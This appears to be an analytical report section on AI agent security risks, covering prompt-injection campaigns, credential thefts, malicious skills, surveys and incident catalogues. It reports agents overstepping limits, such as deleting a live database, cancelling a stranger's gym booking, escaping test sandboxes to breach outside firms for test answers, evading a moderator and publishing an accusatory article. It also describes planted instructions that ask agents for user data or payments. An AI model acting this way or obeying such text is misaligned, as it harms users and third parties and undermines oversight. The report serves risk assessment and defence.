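Neither scan covered email, so no comparable figure exists for the inbox example. Common Crawl also skips pages behind logins and most social media, and it contains no workplace chats or shared documents. Office assistants do most of their reading in these places. The web rate can't be assumed to apply there, because an attacker can email a chosen victim directly instead of waiting for an agent to visit a web page.

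Both teams searched for known phrases. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of the instructions in their data tried to override the agent's task directly, but this may reflect the search method, since looking for wording like "ignore previous instructions" mostly turns up attacks of that type. An email that falsely claims the department head has approved a refund, as in the example from Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, contains no such phrase. The researchers acknowledge that they may have missed implicit, disguised and non-English instructions, and they describe their prevalence figures as lower bounds.

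A website can also show planted text only to certain agents and send everyone else, including Common Crawl, a harmless page. Something close to this happened in December 2026 at a legitimate company. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes how a developer was using the Chinese provider's official command-line tool when, after about an hour, ordinary queries began to fail. Some of the replies contained a long block of English text addressed to his AI agent. It asked the agent to send back:

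- the computer's login name and an email address from the user's programming work;
- the computer's public internet address;
- the agent's name and model;
- the location of the project's code;
- the agent's task, instructions, limits and tools.

The queries needed none of this. The developer repeated them with a separate program and checked the server's certificate, which was valid for Alibaba Cloud's own domain. He found that the text came back only when a request included the exact string that identifies the official tool. Another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour.

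Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent the prompts. It said a user's frequent calls had triggered them as a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, and that it would no longer return such countermeasures as prompts. This explanation doesn't fully account for the developer's tests, in which a single request was enough to trigger the prompts. The developer sent no data, and The Hacker News found no evidence that any agent had.

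Alibaba Cloud's motive resembles that of the many website owners who plant text to identify bots. Those owners mostly ask for a telltale word in reply, while Alibaba Cloud asked for details of the user's machine and work. Scanning web pages wouldn't have found this text, and a rule that lets an agent contact only trusted suppliers wouldn't have blocked it, since the supplier sent it. Limits on what the agent could read and send would still have helped.

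### Attempts to make money

By the summer of 2026, some attackers were planting instructions for AI agents in web pages to make money. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two such campaigns found by the security company Zscaler. In both, the attackers first raised their sites' search rankings so that agents would be more likely to find them. Random sampling of the web can therefore underestimate the danger.

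One site posed as the documentation for a Python library, a package of ready-made code. Its hidden text instructed coding agents to buy a worthless \$3 licence key, supposedly needed to fix an error, and explained how to send the money to a cryptocurrency wallet. The site also tried to cheat human programmers. The other site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and instructed agents to treat it as the authoritative DeBank and rank it first.

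Zscaler tested both sites with its own agent, running it on 26 different models. Four paid for the fake key. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the fake DeBank site as legitimate when they had no trusted reference for the real one. No model made this mistake when it could compare the fake with the real site. Giving agents the known addresses of services that handle money is therefore a fairly easy way to prevent some failures of this kind.

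Zscaler ran these tests in a sandbox, so the four payments are evidence of how models behave but don't show whether any real user's agent paid. A \$3 charge would fit under almost any spending cap, and a user who has approved dozens of small steps might well approve it. But the fraudster would need a thousand paying agents to make \$3,000. Google notes that attackers weigh costs against benefits, and expects these attacks to increase as agents become more valuable targets and criminals use their own agents to automate the work.

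Thieves can also steal credentials directly, without fooling a model. Most self-hosted agents need at least one AI API key, which lets a program use a paid model at the owner's expense. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, hrbrmstr (2026) describes a small network of bait servers that he runs with Glenn Thorpe. The servers hold files of fake cloud credentials that trigger an alert when somebody tries to use them. The pair caught a visitor collecting these files while posing as the web crawler GrokBot. This shows that thieves are looking for credentials, but the servers have no real users, so they can't show how many people have lost a key.

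### Malicious skills

The risk from add-ons is easier to measure because skills are published in public collections. The antivirus company ESET scanned about 800,000 of them between March and May 2026. It classified more than 25,000 (about 3%) as suspicious and more than 2,500 (about 0.3%) as malicious.

ESET calls a skill suspicious if a minor change could turn it malicious. The malicious skills included programs that steal passwords and payment details, and backdoors that give an attacker access to the computer. The number of malicious skills is therefore the better measure of present danger. ESET sells security software and offers a free skill scanner, so it benefits if people worry about skills, but it did publish both numbers and the total.

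A user who installed ten skills at random from this collection would have about a 3% chance of getting at least one malicious one:

$$1-(1-0.003)^{10} \approx 3\%$$

People don't choose skills at random. A skill with thousands of users and a known author is probably safer than average, but a criminal will advertise a malicious skill as heavily as possible. Malicious skills can also be concentrated in one marketplace. ESET cites separate research from February that found more than 800 on ClawHub, a marketplace for OpenClaw skills.

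Scanning a collection shows how many malicious skills it offers, but not how many people installed them. The same page gives a more useful figure for a related problem. Microsoft found browser extensions that impersonated AI assistants to collect users' chat histories, with nearly one million downloads. Downloads are much closer to a count of victims, although one person can download an extension twice or remove it immediately. The people who downloaded these extensions may also never have used an agent and only wanted a chatbot in their browser.

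### Stolen prompts

An agent sends much of what it reads to a language model, often on another company's computers. Someone who breaks into that company's systems can read the emails, files and passwords the agent sent, without attacking the agent itself.

The industrial security company Dragos tested whether anyone was reading the prompts it sent to AI services. It sent nearly two million prompts to widely used services between July and November 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*). Each contained unique web links and working credentials, including keys to empty accounts at Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Nobody had a legitimate reason to use the links or credentials, so any use meant that someone had read the prompt.

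The bait exposed break-ins at three companies that host models. The earliest dated from mid-July, and none of the three companies knew until Dragos told them. In the largest break-in, attackers copied every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, and those requests contained a couple of hundred AWS keys. The attackers tried some keys within hours and attempted to create their own users in the accounts. The hosts were handling real customers' requests at the same time, so the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

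Other leaks did not involve a break-in. Constantin reports that resellers and a Chinese AI laboratory also used planted secrets, often when the sender had asked for "zero data retention", a setting under which the host should not keep the prompt. *Three breaches, endless leaks*, the company's own account by its research chief Moore (2026), also lists ignored retention settings among its findings. Such a setting is a promise about what the host stores, so it does not protect against an intruder who copies requests as they arrive.

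OpenRouter, which passes its customers' requests to many hosts, removed three of those hosts. It also withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 individual model services, some only as a precaution, and notified customers who might be affected. OpenRouter itself had not suffered a breach.

The thefts came in bursts, so dividing two hundred stolen keys by two million prompts gives a misleading theft rate of 0.01%. Nearly everyone was safe on most days, but everyone who used one host during a particular hour lost everything they sent. The rate also depends on how Dragos spread its prompts among hosts, which may not match how customers spread theirs.

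The study measures a risk that also applies to chatbots, because a person who pastes a contract into a chat window sends it to a host. Agents increase the risk mainly because they send more data, and send things the user didn't select, such as a settings file with a password in it. Someone who avoids agents but keeps using chatbots through the same hosts removes only part of this risk. Choosing the host carefully and keeping working passwords out of any folder the agent can read would help reduce the risk.

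### What companies report

Surveys produce the most alarming numbers. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a survey by Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research and consulting firm. Cequence Security, which sells security products for AI agents, commissioned the survey. EMA questioned 202 IT and security leaders at organisations in North America, Europe, the Middle East and Africa that had at least 1,000 employees and were already deploying or evaluating agents (Lagonsin, *Survey finds AI access controls lag behind confidence*, 2026).

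According to TechInformed, an event counted if an agent had acted "outside its intended scope or authorized access". This covers both an agent that leaked customer records and one that opened a folder it didn't need. The 65% combines the 29% of respondents who reported a measurable impact on the organisation and the 36% who reported a near miss that someone caught before it did material harm. Just over a third knew of no such event.

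So the share with any measurable harm, 29% or about 59 organisations, is less than half of the headline figure. Vendor surveys seldom use random samples, but even if the 202 organisations were one, the margin of error would be about six percentage points either way. The survey excluded organisations without agents, so the result can't be generalised to all companies, let alone households.

In a similar survey published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, only 8% of respondents said that their agents never exceed their permissions. BriefGlance's *AI Agent Security Lags, 53% of Firms Report Scope Violations* adds that the company Zenity commissioned the survey, that 47% of organisations had had a security incident involving an agent in the past year, and that 53% had experienced agents exceeding their permissions. The remaining 39% presumably neither reported a violation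 nor felt able to rule one out. A journalist could therefore write "53% of firms" or "92% of firms", depending on which answer they used.

An agent that exceeds its scope doesn't always cause harm, because sometimes a safeguard intervenes. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, 38% of respondents said that such actions require human approval, and 11% said that their systems block them automatically. Some people would still say that an agent exceeded its scope if it tried to open the payroll system and was blocked.

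Even a perfectly worded survey of this type would not give a loss rate, because it counts organisations with at least one event. Suppose each task goes out of scope with probability $p$, independently of the others, and a company has run $n$ tasks. Setting the earlier formula for at least one success, $1-(1-p)^n$, equal to 65% gives

$$p \approx \frac{1.05}{n}$$

The same survey result could mean that about one task in 950 went wrong, if the typical company has run 1,000 tasks, or one in 950,000, if it has run a million. A careful manager might reject an agent with the first failure rate and happily use one with the second. Large companies will also report more events than small ones because they run more tasks. Most organisations with over 1,000 staff have probably had an employee exceed their authority at some point, but people don't conclude that employees are too dangerous to hire.

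The surveys may also undercount incidents, because an organisation that reports none may have missed some. Mascellino reports that 47% of EMA's respondents lacked a reliable inventory of their agents, and just over 46% could not easily produce a complete record of what a given agent had done in the past 30 days. Although 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, only 32.7% gave them least privilege. Seven organisations most often learned of out-of-scope behaviour from a customer or partner.

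The same gap in record-keeping affects breach statistics, which depend on investigators finding a cause. In the inbox example, an investigator could reasonably attribute the theft to a stolen password and never learn that an agent was involved. Annual totals of breaches caused by agents will be reliable only to the extent that companies log agents' actions separately from their users' actions.

### Harmful events per task

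A few developers have published failure rates with a proper denominator, but these cover the agent's own misbehaviour, not attacks. *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen model tried to send a file to Beijing* (2026) describes a test in which Cohere, a Canadian company that develops competing models, gave Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next a set of tasks from a security analyst's job. One task was to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. Instead, the model looked through a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer tools the machine had, and tried to upload a line of test text to storage in Beijing. The upload failed because the sandbox had no internet access. When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct rule.

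Cohere found this behaviour in fewer than one call in 100,000, where a call is a single request to the model. If a task takes 50 calls and a programmer gives the agent ten tasks on each of 250 working days, that is 125,000 calls a year, so a rate just under Cohere's limit would produce about one such attempt a year. For a service with 10 million agent turns a week, Cohere estimates up to 100 attempts a week. These conversions are rough because the behaviour may cluster in certain kinds of task. The upload in this case also contained no private data. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 worked around broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. That rate would also have to be converted into incidents per year before users could compare it with other risks in their lives.

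For hijacking, the equivalent number would be

$$\text{hijackings per year} = T \times e \times s$$

where $T$ is the number of tasks a user gives the agent in a year, $e$ is the average number of attacks the agent meets per task, and $s$ is the chance that an attack works. Users can estimate $T$ themselves. The attack tests give values of $s$ for particular models and attackers, from well under 1% to more than 90%. For email, $e$ is close to a blank.

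The risk depends heavily on $e$, the share of sessions that include an attack. Suppose a user has an assistant go through the inbox 2,500 times a year, and 0.5% of attacks on the model succeed. If one session in 1,000 includes an attack, the user can expect a hijacking about once in 80 years. If one session in ten does, the user can expect more than one a year. The lower value of $e$ may be closer to the truth for most private individuals today, given how little serious crime the web scans found. But that is a guess, because the scans covered web pages rather than email, and someone whom criminals have a reason to target shouldn't rely on it.

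The companies that run agents and mail services are best placed to measure $e$. They could publish how many attacks they detected, how many hijackings they confirmed and how many tasks their agents carried out over the same period. Their detectors would miss the subtler attacks, so they would also have to inspect a random sample of completed tasks, which raises privacy concerns when the tasks involve reading people's mail.

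## Reported incidents in which agents caused harm

Companies don't yet publish such counts, so most evidence of actual losses comes from individual incidents. These can show what access an agent had, what went wrong and whether a simple precaution would have helped, but not how many other agents did the same work without trouble.

### Thefts through stored credentials

The theft with the most victims involved Drift, an AI chatbot from Salesloft that businesses put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Drift passes sales leads to the business's account at Salesforce, a service for keeping customer records. It accesses that account with an OAuth token, which lets one service act inside another.

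Intruders had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole these tokens, according to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client alert from the law firm McDermott. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the findings of Google's investigators. From 8 to 18 August, the thieves used the tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, then searched it for passwords and keys to other systems. On 9 August they also got into the email of a very small number of Google Workspace accounts connected to Drift. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

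Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August. This ended the thieves' access to Salesforce, but they still had the data they had copied, and each company had to replace any password or key they might have found in it. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that the thieves had also taken tokens for hundreds of other services that connect to Salesloft, including Slack and Microsoft Azure.

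This was an ordinary credential theft, even though Drift is an AI product. Nothing in Google's account suggests that anyone fooled the chatbot. The thieves used its tokens directly, and the theft would have worked equally well against a newsletter tool with the same access. It still matters for agents, because a vendor that holds tokens for thousands of customers is an attractive target. Such thefts are also hard to notice because the attacker stays within the access already granted to a legitimate user, as Joshua Wright, a security specialist quoted by Krebs on Security, points out.

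A company that had never connected Drift would have escaped this theft, but a ban on AI agents would be a clumsy way to get that protection because it would leave every other connected tool in place. Narrowing Drift's access would have been a smaller step. For example, the thieves retrieved support cases, which a sales chatbot probably has little need to read. Companies that kept passwords out of those cases would still have lost customer data, but not the passwords to their other systems.

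A similar theft affected Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, in spring 2026. One of its employees used a tool from Context.ai, which the security training organisation SANS describes as a supplier of enterprise AI agents. An attacker broke into Context.ai and stole a token for the employee's Google account. Trend Micro dates the token's first use to March. According to Vercel (2026), the attacker took over the Google account, then the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached internal systems that held customers' environment variables. These are settings in which programmers often store database passwords and API keys.

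Vercel says the theft affected a limited subset of customers, and it later found a few more affected accounts. It told affected customers to replace the exposed credentials and warned that deleting a project or an entire account was not enough, because copied secrets may still work. It closed the incident on 16 October, six months after its first bulletin.

Here too, there is no sign that anyone tricked a model. The customers had no say, because a single Vercel employee had connected the tool. A ban on AI agents at Vercel would have closed this route if staff had obeyed it, and so would a rule that an administrator must approve any outside app before it can connect to a work account. Vercel lets customers mark a variable as "sensitive", and the attacker decrypted only variables without that mark. Vercel has since strengthened its default settings.

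### A planted bug report

Planted text played a part in an attack on users of Cline, a coding assistant. According to an account by Grith quoted in Krebs on Security (2026), the attack began on 28 January 2026, when an attacker opened a bug report on the project's public page. The title looked like a note about performance but contained an instruction to install a package from elsewhere. The attacker then exploited several other weaknesses to get a malicious package sent to Cline's users as an official update. The update installed a second AI agent that users had not chosen or set up.

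Grith calls this the supply-chain equivalent of a confused deputy. The developers had authorised Cline to act on their computers, and the attacker used that authority to install another agent. The immediate damage was modest because the victims could remove the unwanted agent once they knew about it, but the attacker could have used the same method to install a program that steals passwords.

Programmers who avoided Cline were safe from this attack, and those who waited a few days before installing updates probably were too. The project could have prevented it by applying Meta's Rule of Two. An AI system that reads bug reports from strangers should be unable to influence what the project releases.

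Individuals can also lose credentials even when no one has planted text for the agent to read, as the OpenClaw owner did in the Hudson Rock case. Running the agent on a separate computer, or giving it keys with low limits, would have reduced that loss.

### Cyera's catalogue

Agents have also destroyed data with no attacker involved. The largest collection of such cases comes from Cyera, which sells data security products and so benefits if customers worry about agents. For *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), its researchers gathered 7,246 public records covering September 2023 to May 2026 from incident databases, the security press and online forums. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to filter and sort the records, then reviewed the results by hand. They verified 344 cases relevant to businesses, including 188 in which an AI system harmed an organisation without an outside attacker.

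They also sorted incidents by type:

| Type of incident | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion of data or code | 65 | An agent drops a database |
| Excess access or bypassed safeguards | 59 | An agent uses a developer's higher privileges |
| Disrupted services | 30 | An agent takes a cloud service offline |
| Silent errors | 23 | An agent invents records or test results |
| Exposed data or secrets | 22 | An agent displays private keys |
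| Financial loss | 19 | An agent runs up a bill in an endless loop |

The table adds up to 218, which matches neither 344 nor 188. One passage describes the 188 as cases without an attacker, while another describes them as cases involving companies' live systems. Some of the cases have little to do with agents. In one, Sears left the records of its customer-service chatbot in a database that anyone could open. Three other cases are endless loops that each cost \$47,000, so the catalogue may include the same story more than once.

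The catalogue of 188 cases is therefore more useful as a list of leads than as a measurement. It does support the rough conclusion that deletion is the most common type of reported harm and that coding agents cause most of it. Halamish and Tokarev found 27 cases between January and November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, when businesses began to adopt coding agents widely. This rise doesn't show that agents have become more dangerous, because more agents will produce more accidents even if each agent becomes safer.

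### Deleted databases and disks

The best-known deletion happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* draws on a post that founder Jer Crane wrote the next day. Crane was using the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. According to Halamish and Tokarev, the agent was supposed to be working in a test environment. When it ran into a problem with a credential, it sent a command to the company's hosting provider that deleted the live database.

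An AI coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database and backups within nine seconds. Car rental firms could not open their reservations, customer details or payment records. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, reports a 30-hour outage. Halamish and Tokarev write that recovery took more than two days and relied partly on a three-month-old backup stored elsewhere, and that PocketOS permanently lost some recent data.

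PocketOS would have kept its database if it had not used a coding agent, and probably also if the agent's credential had worked only in the test environment. In IANS's *I Violated Every Principle* (2026), the security adviser George Gerchow finds the deletion itself less scary than the fact that the agent's credentials authorised it and also reached the backups. A nightly backup in a separate account would have limited the loss to at most a day of records. A human programmer with the same access could have made the same mistake, although most people would hesitate before deleting a live database to get past a login problem.

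Halamish and Tokarev cite a press report that in 2025 an internal coding agent at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the world's largest cloud provider, chose to "delete and recreate" part of a live system while troubleshooting. For about 13 hours, this disrupted a tool that customers use to analyse their costs.

Reports from individuals are first-hand but harder to check. One programmer wrote on the public issue page for Claude Code that the agent had deleted large parts of his computer's main drive, including user profiles and project files, after he left it alone for about 40 minutes. Another reported that he asked the agent to close one cryptocurrency position and it moved nearly his whole available balance, worth about \$1,446, into his futures wallet. He could presumably move the money back, but funds in a futures wallet can back riskier trades. A sandbox limited to the project folder would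 have protected the first user's drive. An access key that could trade but not transfer funds would have prevented the second incident, if the user's exchange offered one.

User carelessness explains only some of these accidents. Adversa AI, another security vendor, examined nine public cases, spanning fourteen months, of coding agents destroying data. It estimates that users had switched off safeguards in perhaps half of them. In one of the others, the agent acted just after acknowledging an instruction not to run anything. In most cases, the agent was attempting a routine task, such as clearing a cache, and a technical error like a wrongly quoted file path caused the damage. Sandboxes and backups limit the damage from such errors.

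### The gym waiting list

On 10 August 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC reported a much smaller loss that attracted far more attention. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* describes ABC's report in detail. Andrew, who works for a company that sells AI products, used OpenClaw with Anthropic's Claude to book popular gym classes. The agent could act in the gym's booking system through his account, and it discovered that the system would accept bookings months further ahead than the gym allowed.

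Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for one class, and he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It replied that it had already removed the first person on the list, as a test, so he was now third. Andrew told it to undo this, but it couldn't. The booking system checked a member's identity before adding them to a list, but not before removing them. The person it removed could only rejoin at the back, and nobody appears to have told them what had happened.

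Accounts of this incident differ on its date and the order of events. The headlines placed it in August, while the AI Incident Database's *Andrew Bird* dates it to 30 April. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) places the cancellation after Andrew's request to move up the list, but the ABC reported that the cancellation came first. The order affects who deserves the blame. The security researcher Florian Roth argued that Andrew had asked for something no legitimate feature could provide, but that objection is weaker if the agent had cancelled the place before he asked.

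The security company Aikido recreated the situation with a mock booking site that had the same flaws. ClawBeat's *Claude Opus 4.6 Bypasses Gym Booking Limit, Cancels Other Users' Reservations* (2026) reports that the agent got around the booking limit in nine of ten runs and cancelled another member's confirmed booking in two. With only ten runs, the true cancellation rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The experiment makes Andrew's account of the original events believable but doesn't prove it.

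If Andrew had booked the class himself, the stranger would have kept their place. He could also have required the agent to get approval before changing anything in the booking system, and a request to cancel someone else's place would have stood out. A technology journalist quoted by The Next Web now tells his agents to use only the options open to an ordinary user. This is free, but it depends on the model obeying. The most reliable fix was for the booking company to check that the person cancelling a reservation owned it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded by advising individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks.

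It is also unclear who would have had to compensate the stranger if the loss had been serious. Hayden Delaney, a lawyer who spoke to the ABC, listed four candidates: the user, the designer of the agent software, the developer of the model and the operator of the booking system.

### Harm to people who used no agent

AI companies' own agents caused more serious harm to outsiders in 2026, mostly during tests of what the models could do. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had left an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for the answers to an internal test. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists the disclosures that followed. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents, one of them unnoticed for months, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' live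 systems. In August Meta said that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had breached an outside company during a security test.

RMIT University's *Anthropic’s Claude hacks outside companies* reports that OpenAI's agents reached four organisations. Anthropic's agents reached three more and Meta's reached one, for a total of at least eight. None of these organisations had chosen to take part in a test. As with any intrusion, they had to find out what the agents had reached and close the way in. Nobody had told the models to attack them. TechTarget attributes several of the cases to an unintended opening, such as an internet connection that the test environment should not have had.

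*OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* (Townsend, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents made between 15,000 and 18,000 edits over three months to a small German website modelled on Wikipedia, and evaded its moderator's attempts to remove their posts. That is roughly 165 to 200 edits a day, far more than one person can comfortably review. The edits took up the moderator's time and filled the site with unwanted text.

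An agent can also harm someone's reputation. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent proposed a change to Matplotlib, a widely used programming library, and Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent then published an article accusing him of discrimination and hypocrisy. The agent later apologised.

Avoiding agents would not have protected any of these victims. The companies running the tests could have protected them by properly isolating the test environments and monitoring what left them. These incidents are also weak evidence about the risk to someone who uses an email assistant at home, because the companies were testing their models' ability to break into systems, which home users don't ask an assistant to do. The Matplotlib case is closer to everyday use. The agent's owner could have prevented the article by requiring approval before the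 agent published anything.

### What gets reported

Most losses never become public. In the EMA survey that Mascellino describes, 29% of organisations reported a measurable impact from an agent acting outside its scope. Cyera's worldwide search of public records over nearly three years found only 344 cases. If the survey is even roughly right, thousands of incidents must never have been made public, although many were probably minor.

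Private accounts describe similar incidents. In *Poll*, the programmer Sutter writes that he regularly hears from people in different companies and industries whose agents deleted live data, left their sandboxes or acted after being told not to. Halamish and Tokarev say much the same about Cyera's customers. Neither source gives numbers that outsiders can check, but companies have obvious reasons to keep such failures quiet.

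Some kinds of harm are also easier to hide than others. A deleted database stops a business within minutes and customers complain, but a leaked file may leave no trace, and a company that notices the leak can fix it without telling anyone. Halamish and Tokarev suspect that leaks and excess permissions are the most underreported categories for this reason. Deletions therefore probably make up a smaller share of all incidents than of reported ones.

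Publicity distorts the record in the other direction, by drawing attention to incidents that did little harm. Dozens of outlets covered the gym story within a day, although the known loss was one place on a waiting list. The story had a sympathetic victim and a talkative agent, and the incident was reportedly Australia's first autonomous cyberattack. An agent that quietly sent one customer's invoice to another would not get that coverage, even if it did more damage. Engadget pointed out a further incentive for publicity, since stories about agents going too far also advertise how capable the agents are.

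One event can appear in several databases. Cyera drew on both the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, which rely largely on news reports. The OECD labels its summary of the PocketOS case as AI-generated. If an early article contains an error, all of these sources can repeat it, and the repetition can look like independent confirmation.

People who catalogue incidents also have to choose a cause, and many of them sell a remedy. IANS blames the PocketOS deletion on excess access and fragile backups, and says that rogue AI behaviour was not the core failure. Halamish and Tokarev emphasise agents that pursue a task without regard for an organisation's limits. Both explanations fit, because the agent made a bad choice and its credentials let that choice destroy the company's data. This sequence of events is more reliable than either explanation alone. Readers who accept only the first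 will conclude that better permissions are enough, and those who accept only the second may conclude that nobody should trust the agent at all.

### Comparison with the attack tests

The attack tests mostly measure whether planted text can make an agent steal data, send money or run a program. But of the attacks on Drift, Vercel, Cline and the OpenClaw owner, only the one on Cline began with planted text. In the other three, the thieves took credentials and did not need to fool a model. The rest of the harm came from agents that nobody had attacked.

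Part of the difference comes from how people collected the evidence. Cyera looked for damage that agents cause by themselves, so its catalogue can't show how common hijacking is by comparison. The attack tests, in turn, can't show how often agents cause damage without an attacker. Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part I* observes that the standard lists of risks are built around adversaries, and that all seven failure modes Microsoft added to its list in 2026 assume an attacker. Cyera has a product to sell here too, but the observation is easy to check and seems fair.

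Hijackings may also go undetected, because victims and investigators can easily blame phishing or a stolen password. This could hide a substantial number of cases, but probably not a large wave, because mail providers and banks would notice if many customers with the same assistant lost their accounts in the same week.

The simplest explanation is that criminals don't yet need to hijack agents. A stolen token works reliably and opens many accounts at once, whereas planted text has to reach the right agent and may then fail against a good model. This fits the web scans, which found very few serious attempts at theft. Criminals could quickly turn to hijacking if stolen tokens become harder to use or if many more people connect agents to their bank accounts. The record up to 2026 is therefore weak evidence that hijacking will stay rare.

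The comparison also depends on whether one counts events or victims. Drift was a single event but potentially affected more than 700 organisations, over twice the number of cases in Cyera's catalogue. Deletions are more frequent but usually harm one company and its customers, or one person. A large company with dozens of connected services should probably worry most about its suppliers' tokens. An individual with a coding agent seems more likely to lose data through an accidental deletion, and a backup that the agent can't reach is the cheapest protection.

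## What security agencies and experts advise

Security advisers lack reliable figures on losses, so they have based their recommendations on how agents work and on a small number of incidents. Their advice ranges from telling companies to block whole classes of product to accepting agents almost anywhere as long as someone supervises them. Most write for organisations, and few explain what would have to change before they relaxed their advice.

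### Blocking AI browsers

The strictest well-known advice came in December 2025 from Gartner, a firm that sells research and advice to businesses. In the report *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now*, three of its analysts told chief information security officers to block all AI browsers "in the foreseeable future". According to Thurrott's article *Gartner*, the firm defines an AI browser as one with a sidebar that can summarise the page the user is viewing and an agent that can carry out tasks on websites, including sites that require a login.

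Gartner warned that an AI browser's sidebar sends open pages, browsing history and tabs to the developer's cloud service, and that a company can't get this data back. It also warned that the browser's agent can follow planted instructions, enter a password on a phishing site or make a mistake such as booking the wrong flight. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use*, Gartner was also concerned in the same report that employees might have the browser complete their mandatory security training.

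Gartner meant its advice to block AI browsers to last only until companies can manage the risks adequately. It expected that merely understanding the risks would take "years, not months", and thought they were unlikely to be eliminated entirely. Organisations with a low tolerance for risk, it warned, might need to block the browsers for longer. It accepted that a company could allow a browser after assessing the AI service behind it, if the protections are acceptable and employees are taught that anything on their screen may go to that service. TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers — for Now* quoted two executives, one at a security company and one who runs an AI developer, who doubted that this works in practice because vendors won't let customers inspect their models and may change their terms later.

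Gartner's later statements are mixed, though none withdraws its advice on browsers. By February 2026 it had called the security risks of OpenClaw "unacceptable" and its design "insecure by default", according to Security Boulevard's *The 'Absolute Nightmare' in Your DMs* (2026). In April, Gartner (2026) published remarks by its analyst Max Goss, who argued that blocking or restricting agents "is not a long-term solution" because employees who can't work with approved tools will turn to unapproved ones, which are far riskier. In October, Gartner announced that AI risk was rising faster than AI value.

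These positions are compatible if a company blocks AI browsers and gives employees an approved agent. But if the approved agent can't do what the blocked browser does, some employees will still have a reason to get around the ban. Goss's argument therefore weakens the December advice, even though he didn't mention browsers.

Some of the evidence behind that advice is also dated. Attacks on Anthropic's browser agent succeeded far less often in the company's tests of September 2026 than they had a year earlier. This weakens the case against at least one vendor's browser agent on the risk of planted text, but it doesn't reduce the risks from wrong bookings or from the data that a sidebar sends to the cloud.

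Security companies' advice on OpenClaw stopped short of a ban. Sophos' *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security* treats OpenClaw as a research project that people can run safely only in a disposable sandbox without sensitive data. Cisco's *OpenClaw hype risk and my first impression* (2026) is more favourable. Its author credits the developer with improving sandboxing and marketplace moderation, and would deploy the software in a company with proper governance, scanning and network controls.

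### Low-risk tasks only

In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) published joint guidance on AI agents for government, critical infrastructure and industry. They told organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. The agencies sorted the risks into five categories: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability.

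To illustrate privilege risks, they describe an agent that approves purchases and writes to suppliers. To avoid delays, the organisation gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it deploys the agent. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, gains all the agent's permissions, and uses them to change contracts and approve payments. The organisation is slow to notice because the logs show a trusted agent apparently doing its normal work.

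This example also includes three of the other categories. Reviewing permissions only once is a design and configuration risk, because the agent can keep acting on an approval that should have expired. The other agents' trust is a structural risk, because one compromised agent can mislead the rest. The misleading logs are an accountability risk, because investigators will struggle to identify which component or whose decision caused a payment.

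The agencies illustrate behaviour risks with a different example, an agent that installs software updates. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions let it delete the logs no matter who asks.

Most of the remedies are ordinary access controls. The purchasing agent would receive credentials that expire when a job is complete, and the system would recheck the agent's authority on every request. A person would approve actions that are costly or hard to reverse. The agencies add that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

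They also ask organisations to consider whether they need an agent at all. For repetitive work, they suggest considering all the options, including dropping low-value processes. For instance, an ordinary program could approve repeat orders under \$100 from known suppliers. A deceptive message couldn't make it approve anything else, although the program would be useless for an unusual invoice.

The agencies' best-known advice is to begin with low-risk tasks, which seems to be a starting point for a careful organisation and not a permanent limit. Elsewhere they recommend widening an agent's access and autonomy in phases. They also explain how to protect high-stakes actions, which would be pointless if no organisation should ever let an agent take them.

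### Advice for individuals

On 11 August 2026, a day after the ABC's report on the gym waiting list, the Australian Signals Directorate gave individuals similar advice. It told them to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to avoid giving them broad access or the authority to make decisions. It also told them to review and approve what an agent does, particularly when it may affect other people. The agency did not say under what conditions this advice could be relaxed, but it promised more guidance.

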